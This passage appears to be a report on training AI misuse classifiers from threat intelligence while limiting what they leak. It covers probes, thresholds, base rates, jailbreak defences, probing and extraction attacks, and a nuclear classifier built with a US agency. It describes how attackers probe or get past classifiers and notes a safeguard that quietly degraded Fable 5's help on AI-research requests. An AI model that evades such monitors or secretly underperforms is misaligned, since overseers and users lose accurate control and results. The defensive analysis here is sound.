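# Training misuse classifiers on threat intelligence without leaking what they detect

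## What is a misuse classifier, and what could it leak?

A misuse classifier is a model that labels a request, an answer or an account as harmful or harmless, so that a company can block it, flag it or hand it to a person for review. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these classifiers next to the main model because a model that helps an engineer secure a network can also help someone break into one. The technique is older than chatbots, and Musser and Garriott (2021) found in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that defenders had already used machine learning for nearly twenty years in tasks such as filtering spam and spotting malware (harmful software).

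Some misuse classifiers learn from threat intelligence, which is evidence about real attackers, their tools, methods and targets, gathered to defend against them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a team that investigates misuse. Its page on the team's work, *Threat Intelligence*, lists better classifiers among the uses of the team's findings. Attackers would want to know what such a team has learned about them. They usually cannot read its files, but they can send inputs to the product and observe the responses, which depend in part on those files.

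### Scores, thresholds and decisions

A classifier typically outputs a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood that the input is harmful. Its developers choose a threshold and treat any score above it as harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for a language model called Beam. It is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The probe produces a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one). In one harmful request plotted in the paper, the score starts near zero and climbs as the request unfolds, and the system flags the conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

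Alfano and colleagues trained the activation probe on more than a million labelled passages instead of writing rules for which words should raise the score. The passages were a mixture of deployment records, vendors' material and synthetic data, meaning examples that a model or staff wrote in place of real records. A signature, by contrast, is a fixed pattern that a detector matches against, and anyone who obtains one can read it. What a trained classifier has learned is spread over its parameters (about 350,000 in this probe), and extracting it takes work.

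A classifier's detection rate is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers on kinds of data missing from their training. Raising one classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut its detection rate for jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) from 71.2% to 59.5%.

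Where to put the threshold therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block, and developers disagree about that. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on activation probes for Google's Gemini models, picks the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two errors and gives false positives the most weight. Anthropic was more concerned about misses for Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added a "safety margin" by setting the classifiers to stop many requests it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

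### Blocking, flagging and offline monitoring

Crossing the threshold triggers a response but doesn't determine which one. Blocking happens during the conversation, and the user normally notices. When Fable 5's classifiers fired, Anthropic passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A flag can be much less visible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a system in which an activation probe screens all traffic using little compute and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which makes the final decision. The probe can flag traffic readily because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

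Offline monitoring classifies traffic after the event, and the user does not see the result immediately. It suits misuse that can't be detected from any single message. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests.

Labels can also apply to people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. These users may never be told about the flag, but it changes the answers they get, and they would see the difference if they sent the same requests from an unflagged account.

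Developers can choose how much to tell users about a safeguard, but secrecy has its own drawbacks. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that made the model less effective, without notice, on requests related to building advanced AI models. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

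### What threat intelligence consists of

In an invented example, a criminal group uses a chatbot to write text messages that ask each recipient for a small fee to redeliver a parcel that does not exist. Investigators at the AI company find the web address in the messages and the payment card used to pay for the group's accounts. They also notice that shortly before a new wave of texts goes out, the group always asks the chatbot for the same message in the same six languages, in the same order.

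The web address and the card are indicators, specific traces of an attacker. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) give other examples in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, such as the subject line of a malicious email or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). The six-language routine is part of what they call tactics, techniques and procedures, the attacker's habits of work. They define threat intelligence as raw traces that someone has combined and interpreted well enough to support a decision.

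Indicators go out of date at very different speeds. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a document from the internet standards body IETF, arranges them in a "Pyramid of Pain" by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom, since a trivial edit to a file produces a new one. Internet addresses and domain names are slightly harder to replace. Tools and methods are at the top, because changing them can mean planning a new kind of attack. The indicators that are easier to change are mostly more precise. A hash matches one file and almost nothing else, while a method may look a lot like legitimate work, since a real courier company also translates delivery notices into six languages. Defenders partly get around this by combining weak signs, which together can justify more confidence than any of them does alone.

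Training a classifier on real attacks has two advantages over training it on misuse that a developer imagines. First, labelled records of past attacks allow the classifier to recognise later ones that resemble them. Without such records, as Musser and Garriott explain, a detector can still pick out unusual behaviour, but a lot of unusual behaviour is innocent. Second, guesses tend to miss the odd, incidental habits that identify a particular group, such as the six languages, which no one would think to invent. Paine reports from experience in protecting public bodies that indicators for Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-testing tool that real attackers also use, disrupted attackers' operations but needed constant refreshing. This is practitioners' testimony rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the argument for using real attack data.

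Concrete evidence can help developers improve a classifier quickly. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a specific way around Fable 5's safeguards, and within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A finding about a real attacker would enter training in much the same way as the Amazon report.

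### Why precision matters so much

Because malicious users are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are malicious, and a classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 95 of the 100 malicious conversations and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Only about one in twelve of its roughly 1,095 flags is correct.

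A better detection rate would barely help. If the classifier caught all 100, about one flag in eleven would be right. The false-positive rate makes nearly all the difference, as the same example shows with the detection rate held at 95%:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | about 50,000 | about 1 in 530 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
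| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 1 in 6 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this point about computer security. It imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would leave a third of all alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop looking at them at a much lower rate than that. Axelsson assumed these proportions, but real ones can be lopsided too. Paine cites a British government service that filters requests for web addresses and that in 2021 blocked about 160 million out of 602 billion, or roughly one in 3,800.

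A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate and some idea of the traffic. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-tests detectors of malicious instructions hidden in the material that AI agents read, compares detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. This still overstates the detectors' performance somewhat, because the threshold is set using the same harmless examples as the test. Alfano and colleagues report that their activation probe catches 93.1% of harmful passages when it flags at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. They filled that set with deliberately difficult harmless cases, so the false-positive rate on everyday conversations is presumably much lower. A 5% rate on ordinary traffic would overwhelm the probe's operators with false alarms, as the first row of the table shows.

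This arithmetic is a reason for a company to use specific knowledge. A classifier that looks for messages about parcels would flag couriers and many online shops, but one that looks for six particular languages, used in a particular order by a new account, might flag almost no one except the group. Threat intelligence is valuable largely because it lets a company narrow its search this way.

### Four things that can leak

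The most obvious thing a misuse classifier could leak is the pattern it detects. If the group works out that the order of the languages gives it away, it shuffles the order. Johnson and colleagues warn that exposing what a defender can detect may lead to "threat shifting", where attackers change their timing, targets, resources or methods to get around the defence.

A classifier could also leak its training examples, which may harm people who have done nothing wrong. The parcel classifier's training records could include victims' names and phone numbers, or ordinary customers' conversations that investigators used as harmless comparisons. An outsider could recover one of these records without learning anything useful about the pattern the classifier detects.

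A classifier could also reveal who gave investigators the information, such as a phone company or a police informant. If only a member of the group's private chat could have known about a certain habit, a classifier that reacts to this habit reveals to the group that someone in the chat is passing on information. Johnson and colleagues note that organisations often share information only on condition of anonymity, and that some of what governments pass on is classified.

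Finally, the group may learn that someone has noticed its operation. If a request that used to work starts failing, the group may suspect it has been detected, even without knowing what gave it away. It may then destroy evidence or move elsewhere before anyone can act. The NIST handbook lists disrupted investigations and spoiled takedowns among the harms of disclosure.

These losses can occur separately, so a defence against one may do nothing for another. If the company monitors the parcel group offline for a month and then closes all the group's accounts on the same day, the group learns that it was noticed but has little evidence of which habit to change.

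### Three routes out

Any user can try to learn what a deployed classifier detects by sending it inputs and studying its responses, which is called adversarial probing. Someone who collects enough responses may attempt model extraction, which means using them to build an imitation of the classifier that can be studied in private.

The trained model can itself carry traces of its training data. Model inversion infers features of that data from the model, and membership inference estimates whether a given example was in it. Both are easier with a copy of the model, but they can sometimes be attempted using only its responses, so this route overlaps with the first.

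Information can leak through publication or theft without anyone studying the classifier's behaviour. Anthropic has published a detailed list of the kinds of cybersecurity work that Fable 5's classifiers were and were not meant to block. Honest users could learn from it what to expect for broad categories of work, and it contained nothing about any particular attacker. People who share threat intelligence often mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that Paine describes, ranging from free distribution to no sharing beyond the original exchange, but the labels restrict only people who respect them. Companies rely on ordinary security to prevent theft. OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and restricts access to them, and a classifier trained on sensitive records would seem to need similar care.

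### The central difficulty

Locks and labels can narrow the third route. The first is harder to close because any useful classifier makes decisions that depend on what it has learned, and users can see some of those decisions. Compare two versions of the parcel classifier, one trained with the investigators' findings and one without. If they treat every input alike, the findings have added nothing. If they differ on some inputs, a user who sends one of those inputs and can see the outcome learns a little about the findings.

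The company still has some room to limit what it reveals. It can delay its reaction, or give the same bland message for every kind of block. These measures rely to some degree on security through obscurity, meaning an opponent's ignorance of how a defence works. Cryptographers have distrusted this approach since the nineteenth century, when Kerckhoffs set out what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay safe even if everything about it except the key is public.

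The company can also block so broadly that a refusal reveals very little about any one threat. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology, which turned away a great many people with harmless questions. Two months later, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic did this to spare legitimate users, and nothing suggests that it exposed any intelligence. But when a classifier is narrowed using knowledge of a particular attacker, as with the six languages, fewer wrong flags also mean that each remaining flag reveals more about what the investigators know.

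## How do findings about real attackers become a classifier?

AI companies publish only an outline of how they use findings about attackers to improve classifiers. Anthropic divides the work into six steps. Its investigators detect suspicious activity, find out what the user was doing, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve classifiers, policies and other safeguards, and share some of them with governments, partners and the public. Leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.

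"Improving safeguards" can mean quite different things, and a new classifier is only one of them.

### What companies did after each case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and demand ransoms. The campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing "a tailored classifier specifically for this type of activity". It also added a detection method to its routine enforcement and passed technical indicators to partners.

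A classifier that reads only text would have struggled with another case, in which North Koreans held remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. About 61% of their Claude use was front-end web programming. Microsoft observed in *AI as tradecraft* (2026) that such workers ask for help answering emails, as many employees do, and that the deception lies in who is asking. Anthropic responded by improving its tools for storing indicators from public and private sources and comparing them with activity on its platform. Those findings stayed in a list, which is easy to update when a group changes its addresses but, like a signature, is readable if stolen.

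Indicators can also identify attackers before there is any text to classify. In October 2024, a North Korean group opened four accounts using internet addresses and domains that security companies had already reported. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them before anyone entered a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two.

Investigators used what Anthropic calls "ad hoc threat hunting" to find the extortionist and a Chinese group that had spent nine months attacking Vietnamese infrastructure. The automated systems had presumably not flagged them clearly enough. These cases are especially useful as training data, because a classifier that learns only from what older classifiers caught will tend to miss the same kinds of attacks.

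Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and biological misuse. Anthropic says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards. For example, after banning Chinese-speaking hackers who used AI agents to search for software flaws around the clock, it added monitoring to catch related activity. The company chose these cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they aren't typical misuse. A classifier trained mostly on such cases would learn more about unusual attackers than about common ones.

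Google describes a similar process in the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series on how attackers use AI. The company says it disabled attackers' accounts and used what it learned to strengthen not only its classifiers but also Gemini itself, so that the model would refuse similar requests. Google repeated in May that lessons can go into either. According to SecurityBrief, a later Google report said that observations also went into the company's internal security controls.

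OpenAI puts more emphasis on bans. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that OpenAI has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that it shares insights with partners where appropriate. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. Accounts in one cluster asked for political cartoons that showed President Trump but left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. A classifier could learn to detect that pattern, but the report doesn't mention classifiers.

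Microsoft's descriptions are even more general. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reports that Microsoft took measures with OpenAI to disrupt attackers' accounts and "shape the guardrails" around its models. By March 2026, Microsoft had disrupted thousands of accounts linked to fraudulent IT workers and described its detections as "intelligence-driven".

### A study of 832 banned accounts

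The most detailed public example of findings guiding a classifier comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts from a larger set of bans because they had enough detail to identify the techniques each user had attempted, so the sample leaves out attackers who revealed little before the ban.

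The team summarized each account's activity, then picked out the methods in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving each. The team observed 13,873 actions across the 832 accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

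Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69% were developing tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

To decide which accounts deserved most attention, Guru and colleagues gave each a score from 0 to 100. The score adds up three things: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors instead:

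risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplying scores makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails, but it works badly for deciding what to investigate. The researchers describe a novice who, while experimenting with a programming agent, accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. On invented scores out of ten, this person might get 0 for malicious intent, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for possible impact. Multiplying these gives 0, so nobody investigates the case. Adding them gives 17 out of 30, so somebody does. The same applies to a user who has built malware but has no known victim yet. The sum ranks cases by how concerning they are, but it no longer estimates the chance of a successful attack.

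Accounts that used lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. The number of techniques an account used was a much weaker guide (its correlation with the score was 0.27). Technical skill was about as weak, with a correlation of 0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores.

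One spying operation, which Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude that let it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. ATT&CK has no entry for this. A classifier that judges requests one at a time could easily miss it too, because the danger comes from how the requests fit together.

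The share of accounts with a score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, citing more requests for work inside networks that attackers had already breached. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their sample may also distort the trend, because it covers only banned accounts with good records. If investigators kept fuller records later in the year, they would have noted more of the dangerous actions and given higher scores to the same behaviour. The trend among attackers in general could be steeper or flatter.

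Anthropic used the results to decide what its detectors should look for. It updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users and extended its activation probes to cover behaviour associated with high scores. It also began developing signals for the kinds of multi-step attacks by agents that ATT&CK doesn't yet describe.

There are two problems with building a classifier from this study. First, the score draws partly on Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. If those classifiers underrate some kind of attack, the score may underrate it too, and so may the next classifier. Second, every account in the study was malicious, so the results show how dangerous attackers differ from less dangerous ones, but not how to tell attackers from everyone else, which a classifier has to do. Lateral movement, for example, is also routine for professionals hired to test company networks. Anthropic handles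 this partly by sending riskier work of this kind through a verification programme for defenders.

The method helps preserve secrecy because each step, from conversation to summary to entries in a public catalogue, removes detail about the particular attacker. Someone who discovers that Claude's classifiers react to lateral movement has learned something Anthropic has already published.

### From evidence to training examples

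The parcel-fraud group from the earlier example shows how much detail can survive in other methods.

The investigators could turn their findings about the group into a written policy, such as a rule against messages that impersonate a delivery company to collect money. A language model can then judge each conversation against the rule, with no further training. The rule leaves out the group's web address, payment card and six-language routine, so a person who reconstructs it learns little beyond the company's terms of use. But the rule is no better at finding this group than one written without any investigation. The company could add the six languages to the policy, but the policy would then be a readable description of what the investigators know.

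Training on synthetic data adds a step between the evidence and the classifier. A language model is given the policy and writes thousands of example conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and the classifier learns from those. The examples contain no details about real victims unless someone gave the model real records. They also lack any attacker habits that the policy leaves out. Giving the model genuine messages to imitate makes the examples more realistic, but the model may also copy names or phrases from those messages.

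Training on labelled real conversations keeps the classifier closest to the evidence. The conversations preserve a group's odd habits, along with any private information they contain. They are also hard to label, because a banned account doesn't come with a label for each message, and most of the North Korean workers' requests were for ordinary programming. A company that marked all of those requests as harmful would teach its classifier to treat beginners' questions about websites as a sign of fraud.

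Stolen accounts make labelling harder. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who collected other people's API keys (the codes that give software access to a model) and ran his own requests alongside those of the rightful owners. If reviewers labelled everything sent with such a key as an attack, they would train the classifier to treat the owner's legitimate requests as attacks too. They therefore have to label individual requests or passages, which takes longer and means more people read the sensitive material.

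Activation probes, sometimes listed as a further alternative, are a type of classifier and can be trained on any of this material or, like Beam's, on a mixture. How closely a probe follows the evidence depends on the examples its developers choose. Its main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because it reuses calculations the language model has already made.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

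Anthropic built the best-known classifiers trained on synthetic data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers used a language model to turn the list into a large set of example prompts and answers. They then created more examples by rewording these, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

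One classifier trained on this data reads the user's prompt, and another reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because they teach the classifiers where a permitted topic ends. Without them, a classifier could do well in training by blocking every mention of chemistry.

In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against one protected by the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The test may have overstated their effectiveness, since language models wrote both the training examples and the attacks, and some participants in a later public challenge got past them.

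The constitution in this work described dangerous knowledge, chiefly about chemical weapons, and not particular attackers. A finding about a new kind of misuse could still become a new entry in the constitution, and a finding about how attackers disguise their requests could become a new way of rewriting the examples. The second use stays much closer to the evidence. Writing rules first also lets developers keep the underlying records out of the training set, which Anthropic's classifier for questions about nuclear weapons depends on.

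*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, mainly changed what the classifiers read and how much computing power they use. The original output classifier read each answer without the preceding conversation, so it could miss harm that was apparent only in context. The new one reads both together. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of computing power, so the system first screens traffic with an activation probe, as the previous section described. The combination needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the new classifier running alone. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the improved system, and the researchers report strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for nearly any harmful question.

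*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a different problem, in which Google's activation probes for detecting cyberattacks did well on short inputs but failed on long ones. Many probes average their readings over a whole text, so if a user pastes in a long program with one harmful request in the middle, the average hardly moves. Google designed probes that give more weight to the strongest readings, so that a short harmful stretch still stands out.

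The new designs helped with length but not with every other difference between training and real use, so the developers also needed training examples from many kinds of conversation. They got the best accuracy for the money by using the activation probe for clear cases and a language model for doubtful ones. Google has since deployed activation probes in public versions of Gemini. These results suggest that even a company with good threat intelligence may gain less from a thousand records of a single campaign than from a smaller number that differ in length, format and purpose.

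### Learning from a single attack

Investigators often have very few examples of a new attack, perhaps only one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether that is enough to build a defence. They took one or a few examples of each jailbreaking strategy, had a language model generate many similar ones, a step they called proliferation, and then adapted the defence to the enlarged set.

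Retraining a classifier that reads users' prompts worked best of the five methods compared. After training on one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of variations on those attacks by a factor of more than 15. The gap suggests that the classifier learned some of the general idea behind each attack, but also the specific form of the examples.

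These experiments used public jailbreaks and 2024 models, and are now mainly of historical interest. Companies have since adopted fast retraining. The clearest public case is the classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report on Fable 5, although Anthropic hasn't said whether it used proliferation.

The pressure to react quickly has grown because attackers can automate their work too. Anthropic found one Russian espionage group using AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. But training a classifier on synthetic variations of a single real message increases the risk of a leak. The variations may all share that message's peculiarities, and the classifier may react most strongly to those. Unlike a rule based on a hundred cases, which points to no one in particular, such a classifier could reveal to whoever wrote the message that the company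 has seen it.

### Harmful meaning or familiar wording?

How much a classifier reveals also depends on what it has learned. Two classifiers may have the same detection rate on a test even though one responds to the harm in a request and the other to words that happened to be common in harmful examples.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined this for activation probes. In earlier research, these probes had separated malicious from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and some researchers took this as evidence that language models represent harmfulness internally in a form probes can read. Wang and colleagues noticed that the same probes did poorly on data from other sources and suspected that the probes were relying on superficial patterns.

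To check this, they first trained very simple classifiers that only count short sequences of words and have no access to a language model's internal states. These did about as well as the activation probes on the original data, so a high score there didn't require any grasp of meaning. Next, they rewrote malicious prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure. A request for instructions to make a weapon might become a request for instructions to make bread. The activation probes often still classified the harmless versions as malicious. In further tests, they traced the errors to the form of an instruction and to particular trigger words.

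This is good evidence against trusting a high score on a single dataset, but weaker evidence about the classifiers that companies now use. The experiments used fairly simple probes, open models and public prompt collections, in which harmful and harmless examples often differ in style as well as content. Developers can make wording a less useful clue by adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, as Anthropic did with its constitution. The Gemini team's finding that activation probes need varied training data also supports this remedy. Neither shows that the remedy works completely, and the performance drop that *When Benchmarks Lie* measured on unfamiliar data gives some reason to doubt that it does.

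A classifier that depends on specific wording is brittle, since an attacker can change a word without changing the plan. It may also reveal more about the intelligence it was trained on. If a single phrase determines whether a request is blocked, an attacker who finds that phrase may learn a detail taken straight from an investigator's file. A classifier that responds to the purpose of a request reveals less, because most attackers can already guess that a company objects to fraud.

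Developers may still have reason to keep some surface patterns. One example is the parcel group's habit of asking for translations into six languages in a particular order. The habit isn't harmful in itself, so a classifier that responded only to harmful meaning would ignore it. But a detector that relies on such habits is easier to evade and reveals more when someone works out what it reacts to. A company could reserve these patterns for offline monitoring and train the classifier that blocks requests on broader examples.

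### What companies leave out

It is hard to tell from outside which of these choices a company has made. Guru and colleagues say their findings led Anthropic to extend its classifiers and activation probes, but they do not say whether conversations from the 832 accounts became training examples or only helped the developers choose what to cover. The difference matters a great deal for privacy and leaks. Anthropic also did not say what data it used to build the tailored classifier for the extortion case. Google says that lessons can lead to changes in its classifiers or in the model, but not which lesson led to which change.

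Companies also say little about who labels the examples, how they remove victims' details, and how long sensitive records stay in a training set after an investigation ends. Withholding some of this is reasonable, because a precise description of the training records would help an outsider judge whether they are worth trying to recover.

The lack of results is harder to justify. A developer could measure how much threat intelligence adds by training the same classifier with and without it, then testing both versions at the same false-positive rate on attacks discovered later. Guru and colleagues report neither this comparison nor detection rates from before and after the changes their study prompted. An attacker would learn very little from two overall percentages, and readers could use them to judge whether the gain from using real cases is large enough to justify the risk of exposing them.

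## Can a detector be built from secrets that must stay secret?

Anthropic could decide how much of its own evidence about extortionists or fraudulent job applicants to put into a classifier. It has no such choice about nuclear weapons, because governments classify much of the relevant knowledge and can't simply share it with a private company. In August 2025, Anthropic nevertheless announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that monitors the nuclear stockpile. The NNSA contributed its expertise without handing over the classified facts behind it.

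Other fields have solved similar problems differently. Internet companies recognise known images of child abuse without keeping copies, and DNA manufacturers can check orders against a list of hazards without being able to read the list. Both methods hide some things better than the nuclear classifier does, but they work only when someone can list in advance what to look for.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

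In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would help someone misuse nuclear technology, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that they worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The setting matters because an expert's question can itself reveal sensitive information. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

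After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. (In threat intelligence, indicators are instead traces of a particular attacker.) Anthropic says the agency developed the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to see it. The agency presumably withheld anything more highly classified.

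Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier, but the company hasn't explained exactly how. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, while Anthropic's own account mentions them only for testing. The method would matter if someone stole the classifier, because written instructions are far easier to read than a trained classifier's parameters.

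To test the classifier, the two organisations needed reliably labelled conversations, but neither could supply real ones because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The NNSA therefore provided some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic prompts. Anthropic ran the test cases through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores agreed with the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

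Synthetic data let the agency judge the classifier without reading anyone's conversations with Claude, and let Anthropic learn whether a label was right without learning the classified reason. Anthropic says bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

### What a test on about 80 harmless prompts can show

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, a somewhat stronger conclusion than the results support.

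Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three percentages are enough to work out the proportions. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.948 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.962

and *p* is 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%. If the test had about 300 prompts, some 220 of them were concerning and only about 80 were harmless.

Getting all 80 right is a good result, but a classifier with a false-positive rate above zero could do the same by luck. If it wrongly flagged 3.7% of such prompts, its chance of getting through 80 without an error would be 0.963^80, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%. The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating this upper limit. After *n* attempts without an error, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/80, or 3.75%.

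This range is very wide for a system that mostly monitors innocent people. If 100,000 people had harmless conversations about nuclear topics, a false-positive rate of 3.7% would produce 3,700 wrong flags, and a rate of 0.01% would produce ten. The test can't distinguish between these rates. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives. A language model can easily write 3,000 prompts, but NNSA experts would have to find the time to check them.

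The detection rate has better support because it comes from more prompts. The classifier missed about a dozen of the 220 concerning ones, so its true detection rate on prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. Axios at first reported the missed 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, and later corrected the story. The difference matters because a detector that misses one harmful conversation in 20 is still useful, while a false-positive rate of 5% would make almost every flag wrong, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

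The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% on equal numbers of concerning and harmless prompts. A classifier that never flags anything would have scored 27% on Anthropic's test but nearly 100% on real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless.

Anthropic improved the classifier after each round of feedback but doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts. If some prompts had already guided a revision, the classifier would do better on them than on unfamiliar ones.

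### News stories that looked like misuse

The rule of three holds only if the test cases resemble those the classifier will handle in use. Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic and found that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the clear-cut synthetic examples. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

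A larger test might not have revealed this problem. If nobody had thought to include questions about current events, Anthropic could have tested thousands of harmless prompts about coursework and medicine, reduced the margin of error to almost nothing, and still missed it. Synthetic data covers only the cases its writers think of or their model generates. This limitation is worse when the people who know the subject best can't speak freely about it.

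Anthropic corrected the wrong flags with what it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A question about a country's nuclear programme might look worrying on its own, but much less so among many similar questions asked during the same news event. This correction suits offline monitoring, but it would come too late for a user whose conversation the classifier had already blocked.

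Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of the company's own testers, who didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test in one respect, since nobody had adapted the prompts to the classifier. But like the synthetic prompts, theirs were imitations of misuse. Anthropic doesn't describe the classifier catching any real attempt at nuclear misuse, which may just mean that such attempts are very rare. It also gives no false-positive rate for real traffic, although it could publish one without revealing anything on the NNSA's list.

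### What the barrier protects and what it costs

The main strength of this design is that it puts a ceiling on leaks. Suppose Anthropic used nothing secret except what the NNSA gave it: the list, the example prompts and the feedback. Then even a person who stole the classifier and understood it perfectly could learn no more about the classified facts than those materials reveal. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If *S* is the secret, *M* is the material that the agency released and *C* is the classifier, then

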